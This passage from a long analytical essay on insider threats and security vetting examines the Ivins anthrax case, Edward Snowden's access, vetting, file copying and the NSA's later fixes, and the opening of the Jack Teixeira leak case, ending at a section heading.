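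In April 2004 an FBI agent accompanied Ivins into a containment suite to seize the flask RMR-1029. Five months later, the Army granted him his clearance. In March 2005 he acknowledged to FBI agents that he had been seeing a psychologist and had been diagnosed with paranoid personality disorder. He said he was better and no longer took his antidepressant. He spent several months out of the containment suites afterwards but still had access to the Ames strain in 2007. Investigators were suspicious of him by 2004, but the FBI did not question any of his current or former clinicians until July 2008, according to The Bulletin.

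Jeffrey Taylor, the US attorney in Washington, said that investigators told the laboratory of their concerns once they began to focus on Ivins, but he did not say when that was. *Delving into the suspect's state of mind*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Geoff Morrell, a Pentagon spokesman, said the Defense Department took "precautions below the radar" when a suspect kept a clearance, because revoking it would probably jeopardise the investigation. So in these later years officials had information about Ivins and left him in place, perhaps to avoid alerting him, which was a considerable risk if he was the mailer.

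Many of his colleagues noticed his decline in the final months, including a black eye from a drunken fall, and the panel criticised their "complacency" in not reporting it. He had already lost his access to the laboratories by then, but he was still coming to work.

In July 2008 a therapist, Jean Duley, finally petitioned to have Ivins confined after he told her therapy group that he had a gun, a bulletproof vest and a list of co-workers. She told a court on 24 July that he had claimed in therapy to have tried to kill several people with poison as long ago as 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Therapist says Ivins was planning to kill*. The panel believed that his commitment prevented a mass shooting. He died of a Tylenol overdose later that month.

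### Objections to the panel

Critics argued that the panel had assumed Ivins's guilt from the start. The panel said that it had "no predispositions" about his guilt, yet it concluded that he had sent the letters. In *Use of Psychological Profile to Infer Ivins's Guilt Is Problematic*, published in The Hospitalist, forensic psychiatrist Annette Hanson said she thought this broke her profession's ethical rules, under which psychiatrists should distinguish verified facts from inferences. She noted that most courts will not admit a psychological profile as evidence of guilt. She added that a profile of bioterrorists would be especially unreliable because there have been so few.

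The panel also relied on disputed science. emptywheel's critical blog post *FBI's Shrinks-4-Hire* (2011) pointed out that the panel's executive summary treated Ivins's flask as the source of the attack anthrax and said he had the equipment to make the powder. The National Research Council had cast doubt on the claim about the flask only a month before the panel's report came out.

None of the panel's members had treated or known Ivins, which the panel offered as evidence of its impartiality. He died before they began, so they had to interpret other clinicians' notes without being able to question him.

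Saathoff's role drew the sharpest criticism. He has worked with the FBI since 1996, according to a University of Virginia (2023) event transcript. Ryan (2011) noted in *2001 Anthrax Attacks Were Preventable* that he advised the FBI during the anthrax investigation. He proposed the panel and chose its nominees. The FBI supplied the case files and paid $38,000 towards members' expenses. Hanson also objected that a non-profit organisation headed by Saathoff was selling the report to the public, including its details of Ivins's childhood and private life.

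The panel answered some of this criticism. Saathoff said that the members had volunteered their time and that no government agency had reviewed or altered the report before the panel finished it. The report described the members he had proposed as independent and said that none had been involved in the case, though Saathoff himself had been. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's notice *Amerithrax* (2012), the panel had not tried to derive a profile of a bioterrorist, and no member believed such a profile exists. But the report did argue that Ivins was "psychologically disposed" to carry out the attacks, which is still an inference from character to crime.

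These objections make the panel's findings much weaker evidence of Ivins's guilt. They cast far less doubt on its account of the vetting, because a psychiatrist's bias can't change whether an investigator called the doctor named on the form. The panel's statement that the history "would have disqualified him" is more open to doubt than that account, but less than its findings on guilt. The panel was judging a man whom the FBI had already accused of five murders, while an official in 1980 would have been judging a promising young scientist who had sought help and had no known criminal record.

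The report's emphasis is also open to question. Richard Rowley, who disputed the case in the comments on Lake's blog, counted about one and a quarter pages on security in the executive summary, which runs to just over thirteen pages. Most of the rest concerned Ivins's childhood, obsessions and supposed motives. Lake replied that the panel's findings and recommendations were about procedures at the institute and among Ivins's psychiatrists. Both descriptions are fair, since they refer to different parts of the report.

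### Reliability programmes

Personnel reliability programmes use medical checks and a duty to report worrying behaviour to catch this kind of problem. According to a fact sheet the Army gave reporters in August 2008, Fort Detrick had a similar system, under which supervisors and fellow workers would have continuously evaluated Ivins. An employee could lose access to pathogens because of outside medical treatment or prescription drugs, and a supervisor could suspend the entry privileges of anyone who seemed unusually stressed or distracted.

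Ivins received prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and anti-anxiety drugs between 2000 and 2006. It is unclear whether anyone formally certified him under a reliability programme. Any evaluation he underwent did not lead to his permanent removal until after the FBI had searched his house. He presumably also passed the FBI's security risk assessment once it existed. A past commitment to a mental institution would have disqualified him, but he had none until the month he died.

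The Army tightened its rules within days of Ivins's death, barring anyone aggressive or threatening towards others from access to lethal biological and chemical agents. The panel wanted to go further and made 14 recommendations, The Washington Times (2011) reported. One was to require people to consent to the release of their medical records in order to hold a clearance. Reviewers would read all of a new entrant's records and then interview the clinicians who had supplied them. Later reviews would cover at least the previous five years.

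Consent alone would have changed little for Ivins, who had already signed waivers that nobody used. The interviews could have made a difference, but only if the reviewers had talked to the right doctor. The psychiatrist who treated him from 2000 to 2008 would have told them he was fit to continue. Even after recommending that he be hospitalized involuntarily because he was suicidal and homicidal, this psychiatrist still believed he should have full access to agents such as anthrax. The panel therefore recommended that independent, specially trained clinicians assess fitness for duty, and that a treating doctor's opinion not settle the matter.

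The institute also had no routine drug and alcohol testing for civilians who worked in its secure laboratories, such as Ivins. Testing might have detected his heavy drinking in his last months. But he was careful enough to plan burglaries for the university holidays, and there is little reason to think testing would have exposed him.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts who advise the federal government, was more sceptical than the panel. In May 2009 it recommended against a formal national reliability programme for everyone who works with select agents. It found little evidence that the measures used in such programmes, which can include psychological screening, could predict who would become a dangerous insider, and it did not think their benefits justified the extra burden on research. It preferred to strengthen the FBI check with careful hiring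 and a laboratory culture in which people watch out for one another and report problems.

That advice is sensible about the limits of testing, but Ivins's case counts against it, because his colleagues saw him deteriorate and said nothing. The New York Sun reported that an estimated 14,000 scientists worked with such agents in the United States at the time. Reading all their psychiatric histories in full would have turned up many people who were ill but harmless.

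The government settled on a compromise. Since 2012, laboratories have assessed the suitability of people with access to Tier 1 agents such as anthrax. They must repeat the assessment for as long as a person has access, and must have procedures for people to report problems in themselves and their colleagues. The rules, which still applied in 2025, leave most of the method to each laboratory and do not require psychological tests or a search of medical records, so a laboratory could comply without ever speaking to a scientist's psychiatrist.

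### Medical privacy and people who avoid treatment

Rowley called the panel's demand for full medical records "a medicine that is worse than the sickness". He argued that an employer that wants fewer severely ill people in its laboratories should encourage them to seek treatment and respect the confidentiality of what they tell their doctors. If scientists expect a psychiatric record to end their careers, some will avoid treatment so that no record exists.

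Ivins's history gives this argument some support. Nearly everything the panel considered disqualifying was in his files because he had told a clinician about it. Duley heard his July 2008 threat because Ivins was still attending therapy. Under a harsher system, he might have lost his access in the 1980s, or he might have kept it and stopped talking to clinicians, which would have left the Army with even less to find.

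On the other hand, confidentiality did not protect anyone in July 2000, when a counsellor with serious concerns could find no one to act on them. A doctor or therapist can warn others about a specific danger without giving an employer thirty years of notes. For such a warning to have helped the Army, Ivins's clinicians would have needed to know that he worked with anthrax and whom to call at the institute, and the person they called would have needed the authority to suspend him while finding out more. Warnings like this would intrude on other employees much less than giving employers their therapy notes, because most employees will never say anything that worries a therapist.

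Federal clearance forms have since moved towards protecting people who seek help. Under the 2017 version of the questionnaire, applicants no longer had to report most counselling. They had to report hospital stays, court orders, a short list of serious diagnoses, and any other condition that substantially impaired their judgment or reliability. Paranoid personality disorder, the diagnosis Ivins acknowledged to the FBI in 2005, is not on the list, so he would have had to decide for himself whether his judgment was impaired.

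## Edward Snowden: an administrator's access, his vetting and his motive

Edward Snowden was 29 when he flew to Hong Kong in May 2013 with copies of secret files from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. He named himself four days after the first newspaper story about the files, whereas investigators had spent years looking for the anthrax mailer. Since then, people have argued about how much he took, why he took it, and whether anyone should have foreseen it.

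The fullest official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016). The Committee finished it in September and released a declassified version in December. Atkinson's *Congressional Snowden Report* (2016) reproduces the text online. To avoid interfering with a possible trial, the Committee's staff did not interview Snowden or his NSA colleagues. They spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues, so the account of his behaviour at work is often third-hand. Officials also blacked out many passages, including part of the explanation of how he got the files out.

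The Committee did see internal records that no outsider has seen, and its 22 members, Republicans and Democrats, unanimously endorsed the report. Barton Gellman, one of the report's harshest critics, pointed this out in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. He acknowledged his own interest as one of the four journalists to whom Snowden gave files.

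### What an administrator can reach

A system administrator installs software, sets up accounts, makes backups and moves files between servers. The permissions that keep ordinary users out of each other's files would make much of this work impossible. A backup has to copy other users' folders, for example, and repairing a faulty permission means changing it. Organisations therefore give administrators privileged access, meaning accounts that can override the limits on ordinary users. Depending on the system, an administrator may be able to open other people's files, grant himself new rights or edit the logs that record what he did.

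Administrators rarely need to read the files they manage. A technician can move ten thousand intelligence reports to a new server without needing to know what is in them. But if the technician copies them for a journalist instead, the activity on the network looks much the same.

Organisations can limit an administrator's power by encrypting files and giving the keys to somebody else, splitting the work so that nobody runs both the file servers and the logs, and applying the two-person rule to the riskiest acts. These measures require more staff and slow down repairs, which is a problem when a server fails at night.

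### His jobs and what they let him see

Snowden held a top secret clearance from 2005, but his access changed greatly from job to job. This table follows the Committee's chronology.

| Period | Employer and job | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | University of Maryland research centre, guard at the lobby desk | Top secret clearance, but little need to use it |
| To August 2006 | BAE Systems, contractor to the CIA | Computer systems in the Washington area |
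| August 2006 to April 2009 | CIA, telecommunications officer | Communications equipment, including at a post abroad |
| May 2009 to September 2010 | Dell, administrator at NSA sites abroad | NSA office systems |
| From December 2010 | Dell, technical sales on a CIA contract | A post that required no clearance |
| March 2012 to March 2013 | Dell, administrator at NSA Hawaii | File servers and, through his privileges, colleagues' personal drives |
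| March to May 2013 | Booz Allen Hamilton, analyst at NSA Hawaii | More documents, including on foreign hackers |

In Hawaii, Snowden worked in an underground technical support office. Part of his job was to move large numbers of files between internal servers.

According to the House Intelligence Committee, Snowden began downloading files without authorisation on 12 July 2012. His methods did not require advanced skill. He used two common programs, wget and DownThemAll, which fetch long lists of web pages automatically. Administrators had a legitimate reason to have them because connections to remote sites were slow and unreliable. Where an internal website's pages were numbered in order, he wrote a short script to collect them all.

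He then used his administrator's privileges to search other employees' personal network drives and copy what interested him. The Committee also found that he had asked several colleagues for their login credentials to reach files his own account could not open. One colleague later lost their clearance and resigned. In a public question-and-answer session in January 2014, Snowden denied stealing passwords or tricking his colleagues.

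At first he kept the files on his own network drive. In 2012 another administrator noticed how much space he was using and asked what he was doing. Snowden said he was downloading software patches, which was a normal part of his job, and the colleague seems to have accepted the explanation.

To get the files out of the building, Snowden needed a machine he could copy them from. NSA Hawaii was replacing its desktop computers with "thin clients", which have no storage of their own and are little more than a screen and keyboard connected to a virtual computer on a central server. But the office had recently bought many ordinary desktops, and to save money it used some of them to run the virtual computers. He asked for one of these hybrids in late August 2012. They were common enough that he needed no special approval.

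Snowden's machine had a working CD drive and USB port. The blogger Marcy Wheeler called this a glaring security hole in emptywheel's *Working Thread* (2016), a page-by-page critique of the Committee's report. The NSA's systems logged what users did on ordinary desktops and would have alerted security staff to an attempt to remove data. Officials redacted the passage that explains how Snowden got around this. The volume of his copying did not set off any alarm either, because his job involved moving large amounts of data.

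When Snowden joined Booz Allen in March 2013, his new desk had no hybrid computer, so he drove twenty minutes back to his old building after hours to use the one there. His new job gave him no reason to visit that building, but he could evidently still get in and use his old desk. Cancelling his entry rights on the day he changed jobs would have been a simple way to enforce need to know.

The Committee named three relatively simple measures that would have greatly reduced the number of files he took or stopped him. The NSA could have automatically detected the misuse of programs such as wget, disabled USB ports and disc drives for anyone who did not need them, and required two people for every transfer to removable media.

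### The figure of 1.5 million documents

Officials have often said that Snowden stole 1.5 million documents. That is a reasonable estimate of how many he accessed and copied on the network, but nobody has shown publicly that he carried that many out of the building.

In December 2013, after hundreds of hours of reconstruction, investigators still did not know everything Snowden had taken, according to a New York Times report described by WGBH (2013). Keith Alexander, who directed the NSA at the time of the leak, later told an Australian newspaper that the agency could accurately count only "what he touched, what he may have downloaded". The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Lie About Edward Snowden Just Won't Die* (2014) used his answer to criticise journalists who had reported the number of files accessed as the number stolen. Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency,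 said that "we assume that he took" everything he could reach. That assumption was sensible for planning repairs, because an agency that guesses too low may leave a compromised system in use, but it is much weaker as a statement of fact.

By June 2014 officials had lowered their estimate of how much Snowden took. According to a Washington Post column quoted in Hot Air's *Snowden took less than previously thought, says James Clapper* (2014), news organisations had published about 300 documents, and Snowden or his associates had probably given the media another 200,000. He had "probably downloaded" a further 1.5 million, but officials did not know where they were. Kelley's *The US Now Thinks Snowden Took 1.5 Million Documents* reported that the earlier estimate was 1.77 million. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, said that Snowden apparently had not obtained some of the things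 officials had feared he had. Newsweek's *How Much Did Snowden Take* reported that he had looked at many files he could not take.

In these 2014 accounts, the 1.5 million figure excludes the files given to the media. Two years later, the Committee used the same number for everything Snowden removed. Its total also leaves out 374,000 blank documents from an Army message system. emptywheel's *One Fifth of Documents Edward Snowden Stole Were Blank* (2017) adds them back, for a total of almost 1.9 million. Wheeler suspected that the larger figures appealed to people who wanted Congress to pay for repairs. In The Intercept's *House Intel Panel Blasts Snowden in New Report* (2016), Snowden's lawyer, Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union, called the 1.5 million figure "nonsensical", arguing that it reflected what Snowden could have accessed.

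Whatever the exact number, journalists published only a tiny fraction of the documents. The Committee found that by August 2016 they had published or referred to less than 0.1 per cent of the 1.5 million, or fewer than 1,500.

Snowden must have copied at least that system wholesale, because he would not have selected 374,000 blank documents on purpose. He told the Guardian in June 2013 that he had carefully evaluated every document he disclosed. If the official estimate of 200,000 files given to the media is right, he would have had to evaluate more than 600 a day from July 2012 until he left. He may have meant only the documents he wanted published, but he must have handed over many others that he had not read closely. The Committee thought he probably did not know the full contents of what he took.

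### What the CIA knew

Snowden's first clearance investigation turned up one unfavourable comment, from a woman who did not recommend him for access to secrets. A counsellor he had seen recommended him without reservation, and he passed a polygraph test. There was no strong reason to refuse him a clearance in 2005.

Within three months of becoming a CIA employee in 2006, Snowden complained to the agency's Inspector General that his supervisor was treating him unfairly. He had surveyed the other trainees about their grievances and sent the results to one of the ten most senior people in the agency. He then dropped the complaint. Wheeler reads this as evidence that Snowden did try official channels, although the dispute was about pay, training and postings.

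Snowden's supervisor abroad described him as energetic and experienced, but also immature and unwilling to take advice. The supervisor recorded six counselling sessions about Snowden's behaviour between October 2007 and April 2008. When he failed to get a more senior post, Snowden questioned the selection board's judgment in emails to very senior officers. In September 2008 he asked to leave his posting early. The CIA refused, but he flew to Washington anyway for medical appointments, and his supervisors recommended that he not return.

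The CIA also recalled him for a talk with the head of its technical officers in Europe after he altered the software that displayed his performance review. The Committee's summary describes this as doctoring his evaluations. According to The Century Foundation, Gellman learned that Snowden had found a security hole, reported it, and demonstrated it with his supervisor's permission. Gellman added that Snowden had changed only how the review looked on screen, which the body of the Committee's report supports, since it mentions only the font.

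The NSA knew none of this when it approved Snowden. In March 2009 he applied to Perot Systems, an NSA contractor that Dell bought later that year. On 31 March, NSA security staff looked him up in Scattered Castles, the database of clearances that the intelligence agencies share. They found nothing against him and approved him on 7 April. He resigned from the CIA on 16 April, and on 20 April the CIA added a warning to his record. A second check two weeks after the approval would have found the warning, but the database did not alert the NSA to the change. Officials have since fixed that fault.

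The CIA did act on the warning. In September 2010 Dell tried to move Snowden to a job supporting the agency's computers, and the CIA refused him access because of it. Dell put him on leave for three months, then found him a post that needed no clearance. Gellman reported that Snowden regularly met the heads of the CIA's technical branches in that work. In 2012 Dell made him an administrator at NSA Hawaii. Dell knew that the CIA had turned him down, though it may not have known why. The declassified text doesn't show that Dell told the NSA, or that the NSA checked the database again before he went to Hawaii. He passed the NSA's counterintelligence polygraph on the second attempt, after an inconclusive first.

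### The 2011 reinvestigation

Snowden was due for his periodic reinvestigation in the autumn of 2010. The government had contracted the work to U.S. Investigations Services (USIS), a private company that carried out a large share of federal background checks. USIS finished in May 2011 and reported nothing unfavourable.

After the leak, the National Counterintelligence Executive, which coordinates defences against spies, reviewed the file and called it "incomplete". USIS had not tried to verify that Snowden had worked at the CIA or to speak to his supervisors there. He had reported a past security violation of his own, and nobody checked his account. The only character references were the two he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend.

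As with Ivins, investigators failed to speak to the people who could have told them most. USIS's neglect may have been part of a wider pattern. In January 2014 the Justice Department accused the company of submitting at least 665,000 investigations between 2008 and 2012 without completing its own quality review. USIS's parent company settled in 2015 by giving up at least $30 million that it said the government owed it. Snowden's reinvestigation took place during the period covered by the accusation, but that does not prove his file was one of the 665,000.

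### The résumé and the reprimand

In June 2012 Snowden applied for a job in the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations. His résumé described him as a "Senior Advisor", though he was working as a systems administrator. He also wrote that he had graduated from "Maryland High School" in 2001. The House Intelligence Committee's *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) concluded that he had never earned even a high school equivalency diploma, and called him a "serial exaggerator and fabricator".

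The Committee was probably wrong about the diploma. Gellman examined the state's test report and found that Snowden had passed the equivalency test in May 2004 with 3,550 points, above the required 2,250. The entry on his résumé was still inaccurate, since he had dropped out of school and did not graduate in 2001. The Committee relied on an NSA security official for its claim that he left the Army because of shin splints, but Army papers that Gellman saw recorded a diagnosis of stress fractures in both legs.

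The Committee also made a more serious accusation. It said that Snowden found the hacking unit's entrance test and answers among the files he had copied, and then passed the test in September 2012. The Committee's source is a magazine interview with Rick Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director. Gellman doubted the story, because the military gives the test to new recruits and Snowden was a certified engineer with years of experience. The unit offered him a job at about $70,000 a year. According to the Committee, he thought he deserved a job that paid nearly $120,000 and did not take the offer.

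The reprimand came from a quarrel over a software patch. In June 2012 Snowden installed a patch that crashed servers at several NSA sites. A manager sent the administrators a sarcastic email asking who was responsible. Snowden replied to everyone, accused the manager of "finger-pointing", and copied in an executive several levels up. The next day the official in charge of his contract told him his reply was "totally UNACCEPTABLE". Snowden apologised after the weekend, and the manager accepted.

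The Committee's summary puts the mass downloads two weeks after this, but the dates it gives (22 June and 12 July) are almost three weeks apart. The timing suggests resentment but does not prove it.

### Would any of this have justified refusing him?

The strongest reason to deny Snowden access was his record at the CIA. He had disobeyed an order, his supervisors didn't want him back, and the CIA itself refused him access in 2010 once the warning about him was in place. The Committee thought it unclear whether the NSA would have acted differently if it had seen the warning. Officials blacked out the warning's text, and Wheeler thought it did not seem very serious.

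It would at least have justified waiting until someone at the NSA had phoned the CIA. It might also have justified keeping him out of an administrator's job, even if he kept his clearance. A man who argues with managers and ignores a travel order may do little harm as a guard or an analyst with a few folders, but an employer depends much more on an administrator to follow the rules when nobody is watching. The vetting officers, however, were deciding whether he was eligible for secrets at a given level, and they seem not to have considered privileged access separately.

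The other findings are weaker. USIS's faults in the reinvestigation would have mattered mainly because a proper investigation would have led back to the CIA. Lying on a job application is a recognised reason to doubt someone's fitness for a clearance, but Snowden submitted the résumé only weeks before he began copying files. A check then could still have kept him out of the Booz Allen job the following spring. If he did steal the test answers, that alone would have justified dismissing him, but nobody appears to have known at the time.

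The reprimand would not have justified taking away his access. Plenty of employees send one bad email and apologise.

Snowden's opinions should not have counted against him. One colleague recalled him saying the government had overreached on surveillance, and another recalled him defending Private Manning, the Army analyst who had given files to WikiLeaks. If the NSA removed everyone with such views, it would lose many loyal people and teach the rest to keep quiet. But Congress noticed that investigators had been looking for signs of a traditional spy, and it told the Director of National Intelligence to review whether spotting potential leakers required different information.

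The most useful warning came from outside the vetting system, when the fellow administrator asked Snowden why his drive was so full. The question was about what he was doing that week, and somebody could have checked his answer by looking in the folder.

### Was he malicious?

Snowden's first disclosure, published on 5 June 2013, was a secret court order that made the phone company Verizon hand over the call records of millions of Americans every day. These records show who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Another early story revealed PRISM, under which the NSA obtained the messages of foreigners abroad from American internet companies. Snowden's defenders usually begin with these programmes, while his critics usually begin with the rest of the files.

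The Committee concluded that the vast majority of the documents concerned military, defence and intelligence matters that would interest America's adversaries, and had nothing to do with surveillance or privacy. A Defense Department review had found 13 high-risk issues as of June 2016. Eight of them concerned military capabilities and would put American troops at greater risk if Russia or China had the files. Officials blacked out the details, so outsiders cannot check how serious the issues are. The Committee acknowledged that it was not clear which documents any foreign government had.

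The mix of files is also ambiguous evidence of motive. Someone who copies whole networks takes whatever is on them, and a military intelligence network mostly holds military intelligence. The proportion of military files therefore shows that Snowden was willing to take defence secrets and risk losing them as he crossed borders, but not that he was looking for them.

Gellman accepted that the disclosures did some damage but thought they did much more good. He also questioned what should count as damage. After he and a colleague reported that the NSA was tapping the private links between the data centres of Google, Yahoo and others, the companies began to encrypt those links. Encryption cut off a source of intelligence for the NSA, but it also protected the companies' customers from secret interception.

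Snowden has said that his "breaking point" was Clapper's testimony to the Senate in March 2013 that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. The Committee objected that he had begun downloading eight months earlier. Emptywheel reported Snowden's reply that the July 2012 copying was part of his job moving files from Maryland to Hawaii. That may be true, but he had also written to the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012 and to the filmmaker Laura Poitras in January 2013. He must therefore have been planning a disclosure before Clapper testified, though the testimony could still have hardened his decision.

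The Committee found that the personal drives Snowden searched included those of people deciding on a job he had applied for, and that he looked there for files on hiring and promotion. This was an ordinary abuse of an administrator's power that had nothing to do with informing the public, so it fits badly with a purely public motive. He could still have been concerned about surveillance, since people can have several motives at once.

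### Could he have reported it internally?

American law treats an employee who reports illegal activity to an inspector general or Congress as a whistleblower, but not one who gives secrets to the press. The Committee found no sign that Snowden had taken his objections to any oversight official. He claimed to have raised problems with more than ten people at the NSA, but the only relevant email the agency produced was from April 2013, in which he asked its lawyers whether an executive order could override a statute.

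In the same inquiry, the Committee learned that Snowden had failed a compulsory course on the law behind PRISM and had complained that the test was rigged. The Committee suggested that he may not have understood the privacy rules he was criticising. The Intercept noted that the Committee never said which questions he got wrong.

Snowden argued that contractors had too little protection to speak up. The Committee disagreed, but its own legal analysis partly supports him. The 1998 whistleblower law let contractors bring complaints to Congress but did not explicitly forbid retaliation against them. Another law protected people who reported violations connected with a defence contract, but Snowden's complaints were not about that. The remaining protection was a 1982 Defense Department regulation that directed senior leaders to prevent reprisals. President Obama's stronger directive of October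 2012 left out contractors. Congress did not give intelligence contractors explicit protection from reprisals until January 2018.

A complaint would also have gone to people who already knew about the phone records programme and considered it lawful. A secret court had repeatedly approved it, and the intelligence committees had received briefings on it. A persistent complaint might still have reached a sympathetic senator, and Snowden could have tried this first, at some risk to his career. Aftergood (2016) wrote in *Sorting Through the Snowden Aftermath* that the policy changes after the leak were a tacit admission that closed-door oversight had failed.

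### The flight to Russia

The Committee contrasted Snowden with people who commit civil disobedience and stay to face the consequences. In May 2013 he told his supervisor that he needed leave for medical treatment, and then flew to Hong Kong. In June he went on to Moscow, and in August Russia granted him asylum. Gellman agreed that the medical excuse was false but disputed the suggestion that Snowden chose Russia, since Snowden was trying to reach Ecuador when the United States revoked his passport.

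The Committee stated that Snowden has been in contact with Russian intelligence services since he arrived in Russia, but officials redacted almost all of its evidence. In public, it cited a Russian parliamentarian who said that Snowden "did share intelligence". According to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016), Snowden replied that the broadcaster had cut the man off before he could explain that he was speculating. Snowden denied any contact with the services and pointed out that he often criticises Russian policy. Wizner made the same point in Common Dreams' *House Intel Report Accidentally Exonerating, Says Snowden* (2016), and credited his client with "the most significant intelligence reforms in a generation".

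The public evidence does not show that Snowden worked for Russia before he fled. The Committee complained that the intelligence agencies' damage assessment contained no judgment on his motive or on whether he was a foreign agent.

### What the courts and Congress decided

In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records went beyond what the PATRIOT Act authorised. The judges did not decide whether it was constitutional. A month later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection. The records stayed with the phone companies, and the agency needed a court's approval to search them for a specific target.

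In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), a second appeals court held that the collection had broken the law and may have been unconstitutional. The case involved four men convicted of sending money to a Somali terrorist group. The court upheld their convictions because it found that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial.

These rulings vindicate Snowden's complaint about the programme in his first disclosure. They don't cover the military files or PRISM, whose legal basis Congress renewed in 2018 and 2024. Aftergood took this middle view in 2016. He thought the Committee's report contained false statements, but also that Snowden's disclosures had gone "well beyond any identifiable 'act of conscience'". Greenwald argued that Snowden himself published nothing and that the newspapers chose what to print. Aftergood replied that, if so, Snowden wasn't a whistleblower either, and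 that Snowden was responsible for what he could foresee.

The evidence best fits a man who sincerely objected to surveillance and was reckless with everything else. On that reading, he did not want to hurt the country, though he knowingly exposed it to harm. His motive matters little in practice for the design of controls, because the NSA had promised to protect those files from anyone without permission to remove them, whatever their reasons.

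Federal prosecutors charged Snowden in June 2013 with theft of government property and two offences under the Espionage Act of 1917. He has said he would return to the United States if he could argue to a jury that he acted in the public interest, a defence the act does not allow. In 2020 a federal court ordered him to give up more than $5 million from his memoir and speeches because he had not submitted them for the review his secrecy agreements required. Russia made him a citizen in September 2022. The criminal charges were still pending in early 2025, and no president had pardoned him.

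### The NSA's repairs

In June 2013 the NSA began a programme called Secure the Net, which grew to 40 measures. The agency's director wanted all of them finished by June 2015, and that month the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) covers an audit of seven measures that concerned privileged access, for which auditors visited four sites between January and July 2016.

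| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Sort administrators into tiers with different rights | Done |
| Count administrators and remove rights they do not need | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done; server racks at three sites stood unlocked |
| Require a second proof of identity when administrators log in | Partly done; some high-risk users left out |
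| Monitor what privileged users do | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective; the number rose |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not effective; the number rose |

The last two failures occurred because the NSA did not know its starting numbers. Before the leak, staff tracked privileged users in a spreadsheet kept by hand, which the agency could no longer produce. The list of people allowed to transfer data on removable media had become corrupted in the months before Snowden left. After the leak, the NSA withdrew privileges from a group of users and made them reapply. It then reported a reduction from a starting figure it could not document, while the actual number kept rising.

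The NSA told the Department of Defense Inspector General that its progress was "a good news story". It said that it had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, and that no agency could entirely remove the risk of insiders. The auditors agreed with both points but thought the agency should still have had a plan. In some instances, NSA staff wrote up the evidence that a measure was complete only after reporting it as complete. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported the findings when the audit became public.

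Of the measures the auditors examined, two-person access to data centres would probably have done little to stop Snowden, who worked from an ordinary desk. Monitoring privileged users would have come closer to stopping him. The two-person rule for copying to removable media, also on the NSA's list, fitted his method best. Congress separately ordered the agency to apply a two-person rule to its highest tier of administrators and to some in the tier below. Wheeler noted that the NSA took more than a year to set up this "buddy system", although by 2016 administrators needed a second person to download data.

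Even that rule might not have stopped Snowden. One of his colleagues had already accepted his story about patches, and others had apparently given him their credentials when he asked. A friendly administrator might well have approved a transfer without opening the folder.

A later audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), is so heavily redacted that little more than its headings and recommendations can be read. The auditors asked the NSA to identify every desktop computer on its network and decide how to monitor those on which it was not yet recording users' activity. They also found that the agency was doing fewer random inspections of people at its entrances and exits than before. They listed most of their recommendations as unresolved, which means managers had either not agreed to them or not proposed an adequate fix.

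## Jack Teixeira: open access and warnings that were not passed on

FBI agents arrested Jack Teixeira at his family's home in North Dighton, Massachusetts, on 13 April 2023. He was 21 and an airman first class, a junior rank in the Air Force. He had spent about a year sharing secret and top secret intelligence with people he knew on Discord. During that year, colleagues caught him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job and told him to stop.

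Most of the public evidence about those warnings comes from a report by the Air Force Inspector General, the service's internal investigator. The report is dated August 2023, and the Air Force released it that December, according to Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on 'need to know' violations* (2023). The investigators called the disclosures "alleged" because Teixeira was still awaiting trial. He admitted them in March 2024, so this case, unlike that of Ivins, leaves no doubt about who did it.

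### A maintenance job on a top secret network

Teixeira joined the Massachusetts Air National Guard in 2019 and worked for the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod. The wing's analysts studied video and other data from drones and spy planes. He was a "cyber transport systems specialist", responsible for military communications, according to GBH's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024). This meant he helped keep the analysts' computers and network connections working.

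The network was the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS), which carries top secret material between the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. A technician who repairs it has to enter the secure rooms where it runs, log in to its machines and work beside people with intelligence on their screens. Teixeira therefore needed a top secret clearance, which he received in 2021.

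Teixeira's job did not require him to read the intelligence. The Inspector General noted that IT specialists need access to the system to maintain it, but not to the reports it carries. On JWICS, however, the same login often gave a person both. Agencies publish many of their reports on internal websites, which an ordinary user can search.

Some of this openness was deliberate. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, an official commission criticised the intelligence agencies for keeping information from one another, and they responded by sharing far more of it across common networks. An analyst in Massachusetts may not know that a report written in Virginia bears on her work, so it helps if she can search widely. But if every cleared user can search this way, so can the technicians who maintain the computers, and the rule that people see only what they need for their work then depends on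 each user's self-restraint.

The Inspector General found that many people in the wing confused having access to a classified system with needing to know what was on it, and that many "disregarded" the requirement for a valid reason to view it, Nextgov reported. The wing also encouraged its technical staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would better understand the mission. According to WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case*, the Inspector General called this policy improper because it exposed them to more highly classified material than their work required. The aim was reasonable, since people who maintain equipment may take more care if they know what it is for, but the briefings also gave junior technicians the impression that the intelligence was partly their business.

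The night shift had very little supervision. Teixeira often worked on a three-person team that carried out maintenance inspections in the secure facility, and some tasks left one member alone in another part of the building for hours. The wing had no controls to monitor printing and no rules about what people could print. Anyone on the night shift could have opened classified sites and printed many pages without a colleague noticing.

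### What he posted, and how investigators found him

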